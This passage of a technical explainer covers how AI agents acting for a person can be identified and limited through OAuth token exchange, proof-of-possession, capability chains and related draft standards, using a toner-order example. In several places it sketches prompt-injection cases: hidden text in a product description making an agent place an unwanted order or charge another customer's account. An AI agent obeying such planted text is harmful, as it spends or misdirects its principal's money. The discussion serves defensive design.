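Remote and direct delegation both need new features in authenticators and the cooperation of each service. OAuth is already widely used and requires no change to Ana's passkey. She logs in with the passkey, and the delegate receives an access token, a credential that lets software call a service within stated limits. OAuth is nearly two decades old (Flanagan, 2026, *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*) and is probably used whenever someone connects an outside application to a calendar without giving it a password.

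An access token can name the delegate as well as the owner. Whether it does depends on the server that issues it.

### From a passkey login to an access token

In OAuth's terms, the software that wants access is the client. An authorization server checks the owner's login and issues tokens, and a resource server holds the data or carries out the orders. The office supplier might run both servers itself. For an agent that acts for a person, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, recommend the authorization code flow. At the supplier it would go like this:

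1. The application that runs the agent opens the authorization server's page in Ana's browser. The request contains the application's identifier, the permissions it wants (called scopes) and the hash of a secret it has just made up.
2. Ana logs in with her passkey. The page shows her which application is asking and for what, and she approves.
3. The authorization server sends her browser back to the application with a code that works only once and expires quickly.
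4. The application contacts the authorization server directly, proves its own identity and exchanges the code for an access token. It also reveals the secret from step 1, so that someone who intercepted the code can't use it.
5. The agent sends the token to the ordering service with each request. The service checks the token and places the order if a scope covers it.

The agent never handles Ana's passkey. The user presence flag is true because Ana was at her authenticator when she approved access. But the flag applies only to step 2, and the agent may place its order hours later.

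Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), short records that the authorization server signs. Their fields are called claims. The ordering service can verify a JWT by itself with the authorization server's public key. Other tokens are random strings that the service has to look up with the authorization server. If Ana withdraws her consent at 9:39, a service that checks the token with the authorization server on every request can refuse the order at 9:40, while one that only verifies signatures may accept the token until it expires.

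### An application is not an agent

An ordinary JWT access token identifies Ana in the "sub" (subject) claim and the application in "client_id". McGuinness's *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* distinguishes three parties that such a token can conflate: the registered application, the person who authorized the access, and the party that is acting.

Suppose Ana's company runs twelve agents on one platform, and the platform has a single registration with the supplier. The agent that buys toner and the agent that compares furniture prices receive tokens with the same two names, Ana and the platform. The supplier knows that software placed an order, which is more than it would learn from a shared passkey, but it can't tell which of the twelve agents placed it.

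The application's identifier can also be weak evidence. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) relied on dynamic registration, which lets any application register itself with a server and receive credentials. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, calls this a critical flaw because it fills servers with anonymous clients. A newer method uses a web address where the application publishes its details as the identifier, so the supplier at least knows which domain the application is linked to. FusionAuth, a maker of login software, added this method in version 1.70, together with token exchange for AI agents.

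Conversely, a token can identify the agent but not Ana. This happens with OAuth's client credentials flow, in which an agent obtains a token in its own name with no user involved. Such a token is fine for a nightly stock check, but if an agent used one to order on Ana's account, the supplier would know which agent acted but have no evidence of who had authorized it.

### Exchanging two tokens for one

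Token exchange can put both the owner's and the delegate's names in one token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a request that can carry two tokens. The required subject token represents the account owner, and the optional actor token represents the party that will act. If the request contains only Ana's token, the result can only be impersonation.

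| | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject token | Ana's | Ana's |
| Actor token | None | The agent's |
| "sub" in the new token | Ana | Ana |
| "act" in the new token | Absent | The agent |
| Who acted, as far as the supplier can see | Ana | The agent, for Ana |

The last claim, "act", is short for actor. Ana's token can also include a "may_act" claim, which names in advance who may act for her. The authorization server can compare that claim with the actor token and refuse an agent that neither Ana nor the issuer of her token has listed.

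An application that sends both tokens may not get back a token that names both parties. Issuing one is "at the discretion of the authorization server", and in the standard's example of delegation, the server does so only because its policy requires it.

The standard also leaves revocation to whoever builds the system. Jones and colleagues write that the exchange "does not create a tight linkage between the input and output tokens". If Ana cancels the token she started with, the agent's token may keep working. A short lifetime limits the damage, and the tokens in the standard's examples last between a minute and an hour.

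### The 480-euro order as a token

Suppose the agent's software has exchanged Ana's token and the agent's own at 9:36 on 1 December 2026. The new token, once decoded, might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "login.supplier.example",
  "aud": "orders.supplier.example",
  "sub": "ana-7731",
  "client_id": "purchasing-platform",
  "scope": "orders.create",
  "exp": 1796119560,
  "jti": "tok-58c2",
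  "act": {
    "iss": "agents.anas-company.example",
    "sub": "purchasing-agent-12"
  }
}
```

The first two claims identify the token's issuer and the service it is for. The expiry time is written in seconds since 1970 and corresponds to 10:06 UTC, and "jti" is the token's serial number. The "act" claim includes a separate issuer for the agent because another customer might also have a "purchasing-agent-12". Claims inside "act" only identify the actor, so an earlier expiry time there would have no effect, and the agent's authority lasts as long as the token.

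With this token, the ordering service can write the following line:

```
09:40:12 order=80417 item=toner total=480.00EUR account=ana-7731
actor=purchasing-agent-12@agents.anas-company.example
client=purchasing-platform token=tok-58c2 result=accepted
```

If Ben had placed the order through the company's purchasing software, "act" would contain his identifier instead. The mechanism doesn't distinguish between people and programs, and in the examples by Jones and colleagues, an administrator acts for a user.

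The log now shows whose account was used and who acted. Ana can cut off the agent by withdrawing its permission, without affecting her passkey or Ben, although the agent may still use its current token until 10:06. But the scope "orders.create" doesn't include the spending limit, so it would also cover an order for 4,800 euros.

The token's value as evidence depends on how far the authorization server can be trusted. Anyone with the server's public key can verify that the server issued the token, but Ana didn't sign it. Her passkey signed a login challenge, and her consent is an entry in the server's database. If the supplier runs the server, settling a dispute again means choosing between the supplier's word and hers.

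### Tying the token to a key

The token above is a bearer token, so, like an API key, it works for anyone who has it. If the agent's software writes the token to a log file and someone copies it from there, the supplier will record the thief's orders as the agent's. NIST names DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) as a way to prevent many such thefts.

With DPoP, the client creates a key pair before it asks for a token. The authorization server puts a hash of the public key into the token. For every request, the client then uses its private key *d* to sign a small proof:

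$$\pi = \mathrm{Sign}_{d}\big(\text{method} \;\|\; \text{address} \;\|\; \text{time} \;\|\; \text{serial number} \;\|\; \text{SHA-256}(\text{token})\big)$$

The ordering service verifies the proof with the public key that comes with it, checks that this key matches the hash in the token, and rejects proofs that are too old. Someone who copies the token therefore can't use it without the private key.

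This makes the name in "act" more credible if the agent's own software holds the key. If the platform holds one key for all twelve agents, the proof shows only that the platform sent the request. The proof also covers the address of the ordering page and the time but not the content of the request, such as the toner or the price, so the supplier couldn't use it to show that the agent had ordered one box rather than ten.

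Kasselman and colleagues describe another method that fills this gap. In HTTP Message Signatures, as the IETF's working group on workload identity applies them, the agent signs parts of the request, including a hash of its content. The supplier would then have a 480-euro order signed with the agent's key. None of the FIDO2 delegation schemes provides this, because the delegate signs only a login challenge. The supplier has to keep the signed request, however. The signature would also be just as valid if a sentence hidden in a product description had prompted the order.

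### Putting the limit in the token

Scopes are labels agreed in advance, and a service can't sensibly define one for every amount of money. Rich authorization requests (RAR) replace or supplement them with structured data. NIST explains that dissatisfaction with fixed, coarse scopes prompted this addition to OAuth. The application asks for something specific, Ana sees it on the consent page, and the authorization server can copy it into the token:

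```json
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "purchase_order",
  "actions": ["create"],
  "category": "toner",
  "max_per_order": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "500.00" }
}]
```

The ordering service can now refuse the order for 4,800 euros using only the token, without looking up Ana's settings, and it can record which limit applied. The field names in this example are invented. A real supplier would also invent its own, because each type of permission needs its own definition, so an agent that buys from ten suppliers might have to handle ten ways of writing "500 euros".

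A limit in a token also doesn't track what the agent has already spent. Unless the supplier keeps a running total, the agent could place five orders of 480 euros before 10:06, each within the limit. The authorization server signs this limit, whereas a warrant in direct delegation, or a limit that Ana signs with her passkey, would carry her own signature.

### When Ana's company vouches for the agent

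So far the supplier has checked Ana's login itself. Companies often prefer to have their staff log in at one place, an identity provider, which then vouches for them elsewhere. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, ID-JAG for short, extends this arrangement to software that acts for an employee:

1. Ana logs in at her company's identity provider with her passkey, and the agent's application receives a signed statement of who she is.
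2. The application sends this statement back to the identity provider and asks for access to the supplier. If company policy allows it, the identity provider returns a signed grant addressed to the supplier's authorization server.
3. The supplier's authorization server verifies the grant and issues an access token of its own.

Ana doesn't have to log in again at the supplier. The company can stop issuing grants for an agent from one place, and the agent then loses access to every supplier as its remaining tokens expire.

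The supplier also gains better evidence because, instead of relying only on its own database, it holds a statement signed by Ana's company that it couldn't have made up. The statement proves that the company allowed the access, which is probably enough for a supplier that wants its invoice paid, but it doesn't show that Ana asked for toner.

The supplier has to trust the identity provider beforehand, so Kasselman and colleagues expect ID-JAG to be used mostly inside enterprises. It would be little help to a daughter who wants an agent to pay her father's bills, because they have no identity provider that his bank already trusts.

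### A credential that describes the agent

Several groups have proposed ways to adapt these parts to AI agents. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) say a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for what it is doing. They extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, with a delegation credential. It contains the agent's identifier and properties, its permissions and when they apply, information about the user, and signatures.

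The unusual part of the token is its description of the agent's properties, including its limitations. South and colleagues imagine a case where impersonation causes harm well before anyone needs to establish who was responsible. A doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials, so the portal treats it as a doctor and sends the full record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can only read text, so it makes its recommendation without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the login had described the agent's limitations, the portal could have requested that a person review the video.

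How reliably the credential can be traced to a person depends on how that person is identified. South and colleagues require a cryptographic link to the user's digital identity, but they would accept an email account as that identity. The credential is still a research proposal.

### A consent page that names the agent

Senarath (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, makes a smaller change. In the ordinary flow, the authorization server asks Ana to approve an application. In this draft, the request also contains a "requested_agent" parameter, and the consent page should show her the agent's identity next to the application's. The server ties the authorization code to Ana, the application and that agent. It issues a token only to someone who presents both the code and a valid credential belonging to the same agent. The token must name the agent in "act", so the server can no longer choose whether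 to include it.

In principle, this closes the gap between application and agent, but two details weaken it. First, the agent redeems the code in the draft's overview, but in the detailed steps the application redeems it with a copy of the agent's credential. In that version the application also uses the resulting token, so "act" would contain the agent's name even though the application sent the requests. Second, the example identifier, "agent-finance-v1", looks like the name of a software version, which thousands of customers might share. The draft requires an identifier to be unique "within the system" but doesn't specify whether two customers running the same product count as having two agents.

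The example token is also a bearer token. Version 00 of the draft expired on 3 November 2025.

### The IETF's framework for agent identity

The document by Kasselman and colleagues has gone furthest in the standards process. Its six authors work for companies that include OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta, and one of them, Brian Campbell, also edited RFC 8693. It describes an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) assembled almost entirely from existing standards. The IETF working group on workload identity, WIMSE, has adopted the document, and by 9 September 2026 a working-group draft had replaced their version. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which does not make it a standard. The July version was meant to be informational.

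Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload, meaning a running piece of software. Each agent gets exactly one identifier and short-lived credentials tied to a cryptographic key. The language model itself must never have access to these credentials, so that a prompt injection can't make it reveal them. If the agent asks Ana "Shall I order this?" and she clicks yes, her click doesn't count as authorization until the authorization server turns it into a grant.

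They also list what a log must contain at a minimum:

- the agent's identifier and, if there is one, the person or system it acts for
- the service or tool, the action and the decision to allow or refuse it
- the time and a number that connects related entries
- any assessment of risk that influenced the decision
- any later revocation and its cause

Any change to these records should leave a trace. An office supplier that followed the list could answer the first two questions about the toner order, whose account was used and who acted, without guessing.

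AIMS treats the agent as the OAuth client, so it puts the agent's identifier in "client_id" and Ana's in "sub" instead of using "act". This works if each agent has its own registration, but the problem McGuinness describes returns if a platform registers once for twelve agents.

| Proposal | Where the agent's name goes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | A separate delegation credential | Research proposal, 2025 |
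| Senarath | "act" | Individual draft; version 00 expired in November 2025 |
| McGuinness | "act", with a label for the type of actor | Individual draft, April 2026 |
| Kasselman and colleagues | "client_id" | Adopted by an IETF working group |

A stable identifier reduces privacy because two suppliers could use it to link their records, which unlinkable keys were designed to prevent. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026), written after the IETF's meeting in San Francisco, asks what identifying agents means for the people behind them. Jones and colleagues allow tokens that contain only a pseudonym for the user. An authorization server could also give the agent a different pseudonym for each supplier, but as of July, AIMS has one identifier per agent.

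### How the agent's name gets lost

Even with these tools, the supplier's log may contain only Ana's name. Both the actor token and the "act" claim are optional, so the application may leave out the token or the authorization server may leave out the claim. If the claim is present, RFC 8693 specifies how the service should use it in access decisions but doesn't require the service to log it. There seem to be no published figures on how many services log it.

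Developers also disagree about the format. McGuinness argues that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to represent an actor across token types, so companies use their own conventions. A supplier's software that looks for the agent in "act" would miss an agent that follows AIMS and is identified in "client_id".

Another problem is that an agent often reaches a service through an intermediary called an MCP server, which receives the agent's token and then makes its own request. According to South's white paper, MCP had not fully standardised how the server should authenticate for that request, and developers often improvised. If the server uses a fixed key that Ana once pasted into it, the supplier sees that key and nothing about the agent. The July 2026 version of MCP refined its use of OAuth in six ways, covering discovery, validation and long-running work.

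Bearer tokens remain the default, and both RFC 8693 and Senarath's draft use them in their examples. On 3 December 2026, the IETF's OAuth working group was still deciding whether to adopt a proposed setting (Shekh-Yusef, 2026) that would let an authorization server announce that it requires DPoP. Until services require such proofs, a log entry with the agent's name shows only that someone had the agent's token.

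An agent in Ana's own browser doesn't need a token. Perplexity's Assistant shops on Amazon's pages inside the customer's session, so no authorization server issues a token naming it. South's white paper lists browser agents among the unsolved problems because they bypass every control that depends on a service's programming interface.

### Existing standards or a new protocol

The main argument of the October 2025 white paper is that agents often act "indistinguishably from users" and that delegation should replace this impersonation. South thinks OAuth already works well where one organisation controls the whole system and the user is present, for example when an employee's assistant looks something up in the company's files. It may fall short when an agent crosses between organisations, works long after the user has left, or serves several people at once, as when five colleagues instruct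 the same agent in a chat channel and there is no single user for the token to name as its "sub".

NIST builds on existing standards. In its August 2026 post, it concedes that they will have to evolve, but argues that organisations can already issue narrowly scoped tokens and that the loss and misuse of long-lived tokens has caused many serious incidents. In February, Booth and colleagues had asked the public which standards exist for agents and how they might need adapting. NIST followed up on 27 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Kasselman and colleagues also prefer existing standards. In slides for an IETF meeting, they complained of a tendency to invent new "AI" protocols and proposed filling the gaps in the old ones.

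Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, disagrees. He thinks OAuth fits agents poorly and has proposed a separate protocol, AAuth. A good deal in OAuth's design supports his view. The flow in which Ana approves access relies on an application that the server can recognise, a person at a browser and a list of permissions known at the start. The server may never have seen a short-lived agent, and the agent may discover halfway through the task that it needs access to something else. Flanagan reports that the OAuth working group itself spent a series of meetings in September 2026 examining whether some of its long-standing assumptions still hold.

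For attribution alone, the case for a new protocol seems weaker. OAuth already has a field for the agent's name and a way to tie a token to a key, but it doesn't require their use. A new protocol could require both from the start, which OAuth can hardly do without shutting out software that already depends on it. But the supplier would have to adopt the new protocol first, and until then Ana's agent would again be using her browser to order toner as Ana.

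## Chains of agents: keeping names and limits at every step

In the examples so far, Ana's delegate placed the order itself. Suppose instead that her purchasing agent passes the toner order to an agent at a broker, a company that buys office goods for many customers. The broker's agent finds the toner for 480 euros and calls a payment tool to pay the supplier from Ana's account. The payment service behind that tool is the relying party. It has to decide whether the broker's agent may spend Ana's money, although it has never dealt with Ana's own agent.

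### Reusing one token, or using only one's own

The easiest solution is for Ana's agent to share its access token with the broker. If the payment service accepts that token from anyone who has it, the payment goes through. The log then records the payment under Ana's name and perhaps her agent's, but not the broker's, even though the broker made it. Ana also can't revoke the broker's access without revoking her agent's. Tying the token to a key prevents this reuse, unless Ana's agent also shares the key or signs requests for the broker.

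Alternatively, the broker's agent could use only its own token. The payment service can then identify the caller, but it has no evidence that Ana asked for anything or set a limit of 500 euros. It has to rely on the broker's general permission to charge its customers' accounts.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own permissions on something chosen by a person who lacks them. Bucci and colleagues give the example of a compiler, which reads one file and writes its output to another. The compiler runs under Bob's identity, and Bob may write to a log file that contains billing records. Alice may only read that file, but if she runs the compiler and names the log as the output file, the compiler uses Bob's permissions to overwrite the billing records.

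The broker's agent is in the same position as the compiler. Suppose a sentence hidden in a product description makes Ana's agent put another customer's account number in the order. The payment service checks whether the broker is allowed to charge that account. Because the broker is allowed to, the other customer pays for Ana's toner.

Zagidulin and Caballero explain in *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* (2026) that the remedy is to combine the permission with the thing it applies to. If the broker's agent has to present a permission from Ana to charge Ana's account, the same trick fails, because that permission doesn't cover the stranger's account. A less specific permission gives less protection. One that covered every account at Ana's company, for example, would still let the agent charge the wrong department. Bucci and colleagues therefore advise anyone with a broad permission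 to first delegate a narrower one to themselves, covering only the resource they need, and use that.

Giving the agent all of Ana's permissions would be the opposite mistake. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, calls such an agent an over-privileged deputy, because anyone who takes it over gets all of Ana's authority. The paper, an individual draft submitted to the IETF, lists requirements but doesn't propose a mechanism. One requirement is that an action should go ahead only if both the agent's permission and Ana's own rights allow it.

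### Nested act claims

OAuth token exchange can record more than one delegate. The broker's agent sends an authorization server the token it received from Ana's agent, together with a token that identifies itself. The server can reply with a new token in which one "act" claim contains another:

```json
{
  "iss": "login.pay.example",
  "aud": "pay.example",
  "sub": "ana-2046",
  "scope": "payments.create",
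  "act": {
    "sub": "buying-agent@broker.example",
    "act": {
      "sub": "purchasing-agent-12@agents.anas-company.example"
    }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" identifies the broker's agent, which is the current actor, and the inner one identifies Ana's agent, which acted before it. If the payment service exchanged this token for another to call a bank, the new token's outer "act" would identify the payment service, and the two agents would each move one level in.

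The payment service can log all these names, but Jones and colleagues require it to decide whether to pay using only the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". If Ana's company warned the payment service that someone had hijacked her purchasing agent, refusing the payment because that agent appears earlier in the chain would violate the standard. The authorization server, however, may take her agent into account before issuing a new token, because that agent is still the current actor in the token that the broker's agent hands in.

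The restriction seems reasonable because the authorization server signs the whole token and neither agent signs its own step, so the payment service can't check the history for itself. It also can't tell whether each exchange narrowed the permission, because the final token contains only the final scope.

The authorization server must be online for each new link. Ana can cut off the broker by having the server refuse the broker's next exchange, but tokens the server has already issued may keep working until they expire.

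The standard also doesn't define how successive exchanges should preserve or disclose the chain. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six profiles for this, including one that discloses the full chain and one that discloses only an actor. The June version is also an individual draft and expires on 17 December 2026. Zagidulin and Caballero point out that an authorization server could keep the complete chain, but they know of no deployment that makes that record available.

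### Permissions that each holder signs

With capability certificates, the agents can extend the chain without a server. A capability is a permission that names both a resource and what the holder may do with it. Ana signs one for her agent, the agent signs a narrower one for the broker's agent, and the payment service checks them all. The idea resembles the chains of warrants in proxy signatures. Leaving out dates and identifiers, the broker's agent presents three signatures:

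$$C_1 = \mathrm{Sign}_{a}(P_1 \,\|\, L_1), \qquad C_2 = \mathrm{Sign}_{p_1}(P_2 \,\|\, L_2), \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{p_2}(\text{request})$$

Here *a* is Ana's private key. *P₁* is her agent's public key and *P₂* is the broker's agent's, with *p₁* and *p₂* as the matching private keys. *L₁* might allow payments of up to 500 euros from Ana's account until 18:00, and *L₂* payments of up to 480 euros until noon. The payment service verifies each signature with the key named in the step before, starting with Ana's. Then it checks that the limits only get narrower and that the request fits the last of them:

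$$\text{request} \in L_2 \subseteq L_1$$

If the broker's agent changes 480 to 4,800 in its own certificate, the signature by Ana's agent no longer verifies. If Ana's agent instead signs a limit of 4,800, the comparison with *L₁* fails. Narrowing authority at each step is called attenuation.

Zagidulin and Caballero compare three formats of this kind. Authorization Capabilities (zCaps) and the User-Controlled Authorization Network (UCAN) are the basic versions. The third, KYA-OS ("Know Your Agent Operating System"), wraps zCaps in signed digital credentials and adds information about who is responsible for each agent.

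The formats differ in what a holder can narrow. With zCaps, a holder can remove actions, set an earlier end date or extend a web address so that it covers less, such as one folder instead of a whole account. UCAN arranges commands in a hierarchy, so a permission for "/crud" (create, read, update and delete) also covers "/crud/read". Ana's spending limit is harder to express. zCaps have a field for extra conditions that nobody uses, and UCAN has a syntax for conditions but no agreed terms. Only KYA-OS has a standard condition for a maximum amount of money.

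The payment service can check the signatures itself, but it needs the whole chain. A zCap request must include the full chain. UCAN lets the service fetch missing parts from wherever the parties store them, and KYA-OS has the service look them up in a registry. Checking the chain takes little computation. *NostrAgent* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) describes a prototype with similar signed chains, where offline verification took less than a millisecond and the time grew in proportion to the chain's length.

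With zCaps, anyone in the chain can revoke a link by notifying the service that holds the resource. If Ana's agent revokes the broker's permission at the payment service, every permission derived from it also fails, but Ana's agent keeps its own and can find another broker. UCAN has a revocation command but doesn't specify how the service learns of a revocation. With KYA-OS, the issuer of a link, or of an earlier link, revokes that link by marking it on a published list. The holder of a permission can't revoke it, so a broker that discovers its key has leaked has to ask Ana's agent to revoke the permission.

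Every link carries a signature, which gives the payment service much better evidence than nested "act" claims do. But zCaps and UCAN don't mark a key as belonging to an agent or name the company behind it. Bucci and colleagues think it is enough for each party to know whom it delegated to. Ana holds her agent's operator responsible, and the operator holds the broker responsible. This works even if Ana has never heard of the broker, as long as everyone in between can be found and cooperates.

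### A server that acts for the person

Dick Hardt's AAuth keeps the history at a "person server", which represents Ana in dealings with agents and services. She chooses it herself. She can also have it approve a mission, a description in ordinary language of what her agent intends to do. Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Protocol*, gives an example close to Ana's, in which an assistant calls a booking service that calls a payment service. With the toner order, it would work like this:

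1. Ana's agent obtains a token for the broker from her person server and calls the broker with it.
2. The broker's agent contacts the payment service, which returns a signed statement of the access it requires.
3. The broker's agent sends this statement to Ana's person server, along with proof of its own identity and the token from step 1. It signs the request with its own key.
4. The person server checks that the earlier token was meant for this broker, and considers whether the payment fits the mission. If so, it issues a new token that names the broker's agent and, in "act", Ana's agent.
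5. The broker's agent signs its request to the payment service and presents the new token.

The token is tied to the broker's key, as with DPoP. The server should also give the broker and the payment service different pseudonyms for Ana, to stop them from linking their records about her. The "act" chain may contain only agents.

The August draft is inconsistent about what goes in "act". In its example, "act" identifies the assistant, which for Ana's order would be her own agent. But its instructions for building the claim require the intermediary's identifier, which would be that of the broker's agent. Following the instructions literally would name the broker's agent twice and leave out Ana's.

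Without a mission, the person server may not be involved in every step, because some services have their own server for issuing tokens and requests further down the chain can go there instead. To be involved in every step, the person server has to require a mission.

To remove the broker, Ana has her person server stop issuing it new tokens. The person server can also revoke the whole mission. The payment service verifies tokens without contacting the person server, so it may still accept one the broker already has, but any token for a service must expire within an hour.

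| | Nested "act" claims | Capability certificates | AAuth with a mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the broker | The authorization server issues a new token | Ana's agent signs a certificate | The person server issues a new token |
| Checking the chain | The payment service trusts the authorization server's record | The payment service checks every signature and limit | The payment service trusts the person server's record |
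| Removing the broker | The authorization server refuses new tokens | The payment service learns that the certificate is revoked | The person server refuses new tokens |

### The Decentralized Identity Foundation's evaluation

Zagidulin and Caballero edited their comparison for a working group of the Decentralized Identity Foundation. The group reached consensus on it on 17 November 2026, and the foundation's Steering Committee still has to approve it. The seven required criteria are:

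- attenuation, the ability to pass on only part of a permission
- accountability, here meaning that the data distinguishes the agent from the person or company responsible for it
- resistance to the confused deputy problem
- the ability to express rules, such as "only during working hours"
- chains of several delegations
- use across organisations that don't share accounts
- revocation by someone in the chain

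Proof that the presenter holds the right key is desirable but optional. The table gives the verdicts on the first three criteria.

| | Attenuation | Accountability | Resists confused deputy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Through the authorization server only | Yes, but weaker if the application uses a shared secret | Partly |
| zCaps and UCAN | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| KYA-OS | Yes | Yes | Yes |
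| AAuth | Partly | Yes | Yes, unless the service decides on the agent's identity alone |

KYA-OS does best here, but it is itself a Decentralized Identity Foundation specification. The evaluation also finds a serious ambiguity in it. One part of the specification defines the responsible party as whoever answers for the agent, while in another, the resource owner is supposed to sign the first link. In the consent procedure, the service's own authorization server signs that link. In the toner example, a log might therefore list the payment service as responsible for Ana's agent.

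None of the specifications in the evaluation meets all seven criteria. Zagidulin and Caballero recommend combining them, using an identity system to establish who is behind the first link in the chain and capability certificates to pass authority along from there. No standard currently connects any two of these systems, so a developer who followed this advice would have to write the connections.

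### Revocation needs a reachable server

A new link can be signed offline, but every form of revocation in the evaluation depends on a reachable server. The signature on the broker's certificate still verifies after Ana revokes it, so the payment service has to learn of the revocation from somewhere else. None of the systems defines what revocation means when the network is unavailable.

Reece wants the payment service to decide without calling Ana's company for each transaction, because those calls would be slow and would tell the company where its agents are active. The service would keep a local copy of the revocation data and refuse requests when that copy is too old. Suppose it last updated at 9:30 and Ana revokes the broker's permission at 9:38. At 9:40 the service would still pay, unless it accepts only data less than five minutes old, in which case it has to update first or refuse.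 KYA-OS is stricter and treats the permission as revoked whenever the service can't reach the revocation list, so a network failure could also block honest orders.

This matters less in Ana's case if she can revoke the permission at the payment service itself, as with zCaps. The service has to be online to move the money anyway.

### Must each agent have less authority than the one before?

Reece requires that no step in a chain grant more than the previous one, and that the payment service be able to verify this from what it receives. AAuth deliberately has no such rule for calls from one service to the next. Hardt argues that a flight booking service needs to charge a card through a payment processor, which neither the traveller nor the original agent could do directly, so the processor's permission can't be a subset of theirs. He relies on the person server to judge whether each request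 fits the mission.

The example shows that the booking service needs its own authority, but it doesn't show that the traveller's authority has to grow along the chain. The service could present two permissions, one from the processor to use the processor's system and one from the traveller to charge her card. UCAN has rules for combining permissions from different sources. A zCap covers only one resource, so a service that received two would have to work out how to combine them itself.

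The choice also affects who can check the result. With a subset rule, anyone who has the certificates can verify that Ana allowed at most 500 euros. With AAuth, an outsider has to trust the person server's judgement, and Hardt allows an AI to make the decisions behind that server. But a mission can cover needs that nobody foresaw. If the toner is out of stock and the agent has to pay a deposit on a back order, a person server could approve that without a new permission from Ana. For money, a fixed ceiling still seems the safer starting point, because a plausible explanation can't change the result of comparing two numbers.

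Neither approach prevents misuse within the limits, such as a prompt injection that makes the broker's agent buy useless toner for 480 euros.

### Forbidding further delegation

Ana might want to let the broker's agent act but forbid it to involve anyone else. As with Ben's delegate account, Bucci and colleagues oppose such bans because delegates get around them in ways the log doesn't show. For example, if Bob has permission to read and change some data and wants a program to read it, a ban would force him to give the program his own secret. The program could then change the data too, and the log would record its actions as Bob's. Bucci and colleagues prefer a stated wish that the delegate can override for good reason. Zagidulin and Caballero agree and don't count the lack of a ban against any system. But they found that every system either enforces a rule or leaves it out, so none can express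 a mere wish.

Other designers do set limits. In the prototype by Larsen and Moghaddam, each delegation can include a maximum chain length, which later holders can't increase. AAuth lets an agent start sub-agents but doesn't let those start their own. Longer chains must consist of independent agents that each get their own approval from the person server, so there is a visible alternative to evading the limit.

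The disagreement is partly about what a limit is for. A limit can stop well-behaved software from creating chains that nobody can follow, and it keeps the payment service from having to check a hundred signatures. It can't stop a broker from secretly using a subcontractor. But the broker signs the subcontractor's request with its own key when relaying it, so the payment service can still hold the broker responsible for it.

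An agent can also avoid the chain if it has another way to reach the resource. Suppose Ana's agent has a properly limited permission and access to her open browser session. The certificates would prove what the agent presented on one occasion, but not that it used them for everything it did. Reece's requirements assume that the delegated permission is the agent's only route to the resource, so someone has to keep Ana's own credentials away from the agent.

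### Hiding the parties in a chain

A chain that identifies everyone also reveals business relationships. It shows the payment service which broker Ana's company uses, and might show the broker's subcontractors. None of the systems in the foundation's evaluation hides the parties from the service that checks the chain. Zagidulin and Caballero suggest using a fresh key for each delegation. The service could then check that every link is valid but couldn't recognise the same agent elsewhere, and an auditor could use separate records to find out who held each key.

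Delegatable anonymous credentials, a stronger cryptographic tool, let a holder pass on a restricted version of a credential while everyone in the chain remains anonymous. Until recently, they needed signature schemes that ordinary identity systems don't use. In *Delegatable Anonymous Credentials from Legacy Credentials using Recursive zk-SNARKs*, Rometsch, Lehwalder and colleagues (2026) built a version that works with JSON Web Tokens and ordinary ECDSA signatures and requires no changes by the issuer.

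The method uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The proofs are recursive, meaning that each new proof also confirms that the previous one was valid. The payment service therefore checks a single proof of constant size, however long the chain is. With 64-attribute credentials, delegating took 1.2 seconds and verifying took 3.3 milliseconds.

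*On Delegation of Verifiable Presentations from mdoc and BBS Credentials* (Flamini, Gangemi and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related need in the European Union's digital identity wallet, where a person may want someone else to present a credential for them. It gives one scheme for mdoc, a credential format the wallet already supports, and another for BBS anonymous credentials. Both schemes are meant to prevent forgery, but only the BBS scheme is also meant to provide unlinkability.

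Full anonymity is too strong for attribution unless someone can lift it in a dispute. The payment service could verify that the request came through a valid chain and still not know which broker to ask about the toner. Fresh keys and separate records give the service's customers weaker privacy guarantees, but an auditor can still trace the 480 euros to a company.

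## Limits for an agent, signed with the owner's passkey

An outsider can check a chain of permissions only if it starts with a signature by Ana, and her passkey is probably the only signing key she has. She shouldn't give the passkey to an agent, but she can use it to sign a mandate, which states what the agent's own key may do. A mandate serves the same purpose as the warrant in a proxy signature and needs no new cryptography.

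Ganesan develops this idea in the Agent Authenticator, a design from November 2026. He wrote it for coding agents, which change and publish software on a developer's behalf, so the toner orders below adapt his design to a different task.

### Four keys, none of them the agent's to read

Ganesan assumes that any text the agent reads could take control of it, so he treats the language model and every program it starts as untrusted and keeps all keys away from them. A separate runtime launches the agent and owns its network connections. The Agent Authenticator, a separate background program, holds keys in secure hardware, compares each request with the mandate, and signs.

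| Key | Holder | Purpose | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver key | Ana's own authenticator | Signs mandates and approves single actions | Long |
| Identity key | Agent Authenticator | Identifies this Agent Authenticator | As long as the device or cloud environment |
| Agent credential key | Agent Authenticator, one for each agent and service | Signs the agent's requests to that service | Until the mandate expires or someone revokes the key; in the cloud, one task |
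| Evidence key | Agent Authenticator | Signs the log of the agent's actions | Replaced periodically |

The approver key is an ordinary passkey. The agent credential key is the agent's counterpart to one, and it works at only one service.

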